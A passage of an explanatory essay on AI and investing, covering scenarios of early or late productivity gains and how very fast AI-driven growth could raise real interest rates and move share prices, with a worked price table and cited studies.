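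If the productivity gains come early and AI companies keep much of them, most people who own a broad range of AI shares do well. The losers are those who chose the wrong lab or borrowed so much that a temporary fall in share prices wiped them out.

If the productivity gains come early but competition pushes prices down, AI can transform the economy while shareholders in the companies that make it lose heavily. Investors who own a fund that covers the whole stock market may recover some of the loss through banks, retailers and other companies that use AI.

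If the gains come late but the companies capture a large share of them, this favours patient investors without debts. They may face a long slump before the profits, as Amazon's investors did. But if the companies had to issue 50% more shares while waiting, an early buyer's return would drop from 4.7% to 1.9% a year. An investor who waited until year 5 and bought the same companies for $2 trillion after a crash would earn 14.9% a year from then on, if the companies issued no further shares.

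A late gain with a low capture share is closest to the British railways of the 1840s, which benefited the country but gave most shareholders poor returns. Debt would be especially dangerous in this case, because the profits might never cover it. A delay may also make a low capture share more likely by giving rivals more time to catch up.

### What if AI makes the economy grow very fast?

Much faster growth sounds like the best possible news for shareholders, but it would probably raise interest rates too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Lenders can therefore charge a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The standard formula is:

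real interest rate = impatience + (preference for even spending × growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. The preference for even spending is how strongly they dislike being poor now and rich later. If impatience is 1% and the preference for even spending is 1, the real interest rate is 3% when growth is 2%, and 11% when growth is 10%. Chow and colleagues say a serious risk that AI causes human extinction would also raise rates, since people would see less point in saving.

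Share prices could go either way. Profits would grow faster, but investors would discount them at a higher rate. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, its payments grow as fast as the economy, and impatience and compensation for risk together come to 5%. Using the formula for steadily growing payments:

| Preference for even spending | Price at 2% growth | Price at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $111 | $200 |
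| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $71 | $33 |

Economists disagree about the right value for this preference, so they can't say whether faster growth would raise or lower share prices overall. AI companies would do better than the table suggests if their profits grew faster than the economy. Companies that had to refinance large debts could fail because of the higher rates, even if AI exceeded expectations.

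Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap heavily, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth brought medical treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall.

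Competition for wealth could also push interest rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers a future in which AI does the work and people who are already wealthy control more of the AI. In his model, people compete to become wealthy before that AI arrives, which raises interest rates substantially in the meantime.

In 2023 and 2024, bond investors did not seem to expect rapid growth. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reports a study which found that long-term American bond yields fell on average around major AI releases and stayed lower for weeks. Chow and colleagues would predict the opposite if the releases had made investors expect much faster growth. The AI models released then were far weaker than the ones of late 2026, so investors' expectations may have changed since. Yields were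 high by December 2026, but government deficits and an expected rise in the Federal Reserve's rate could explain that without AI.
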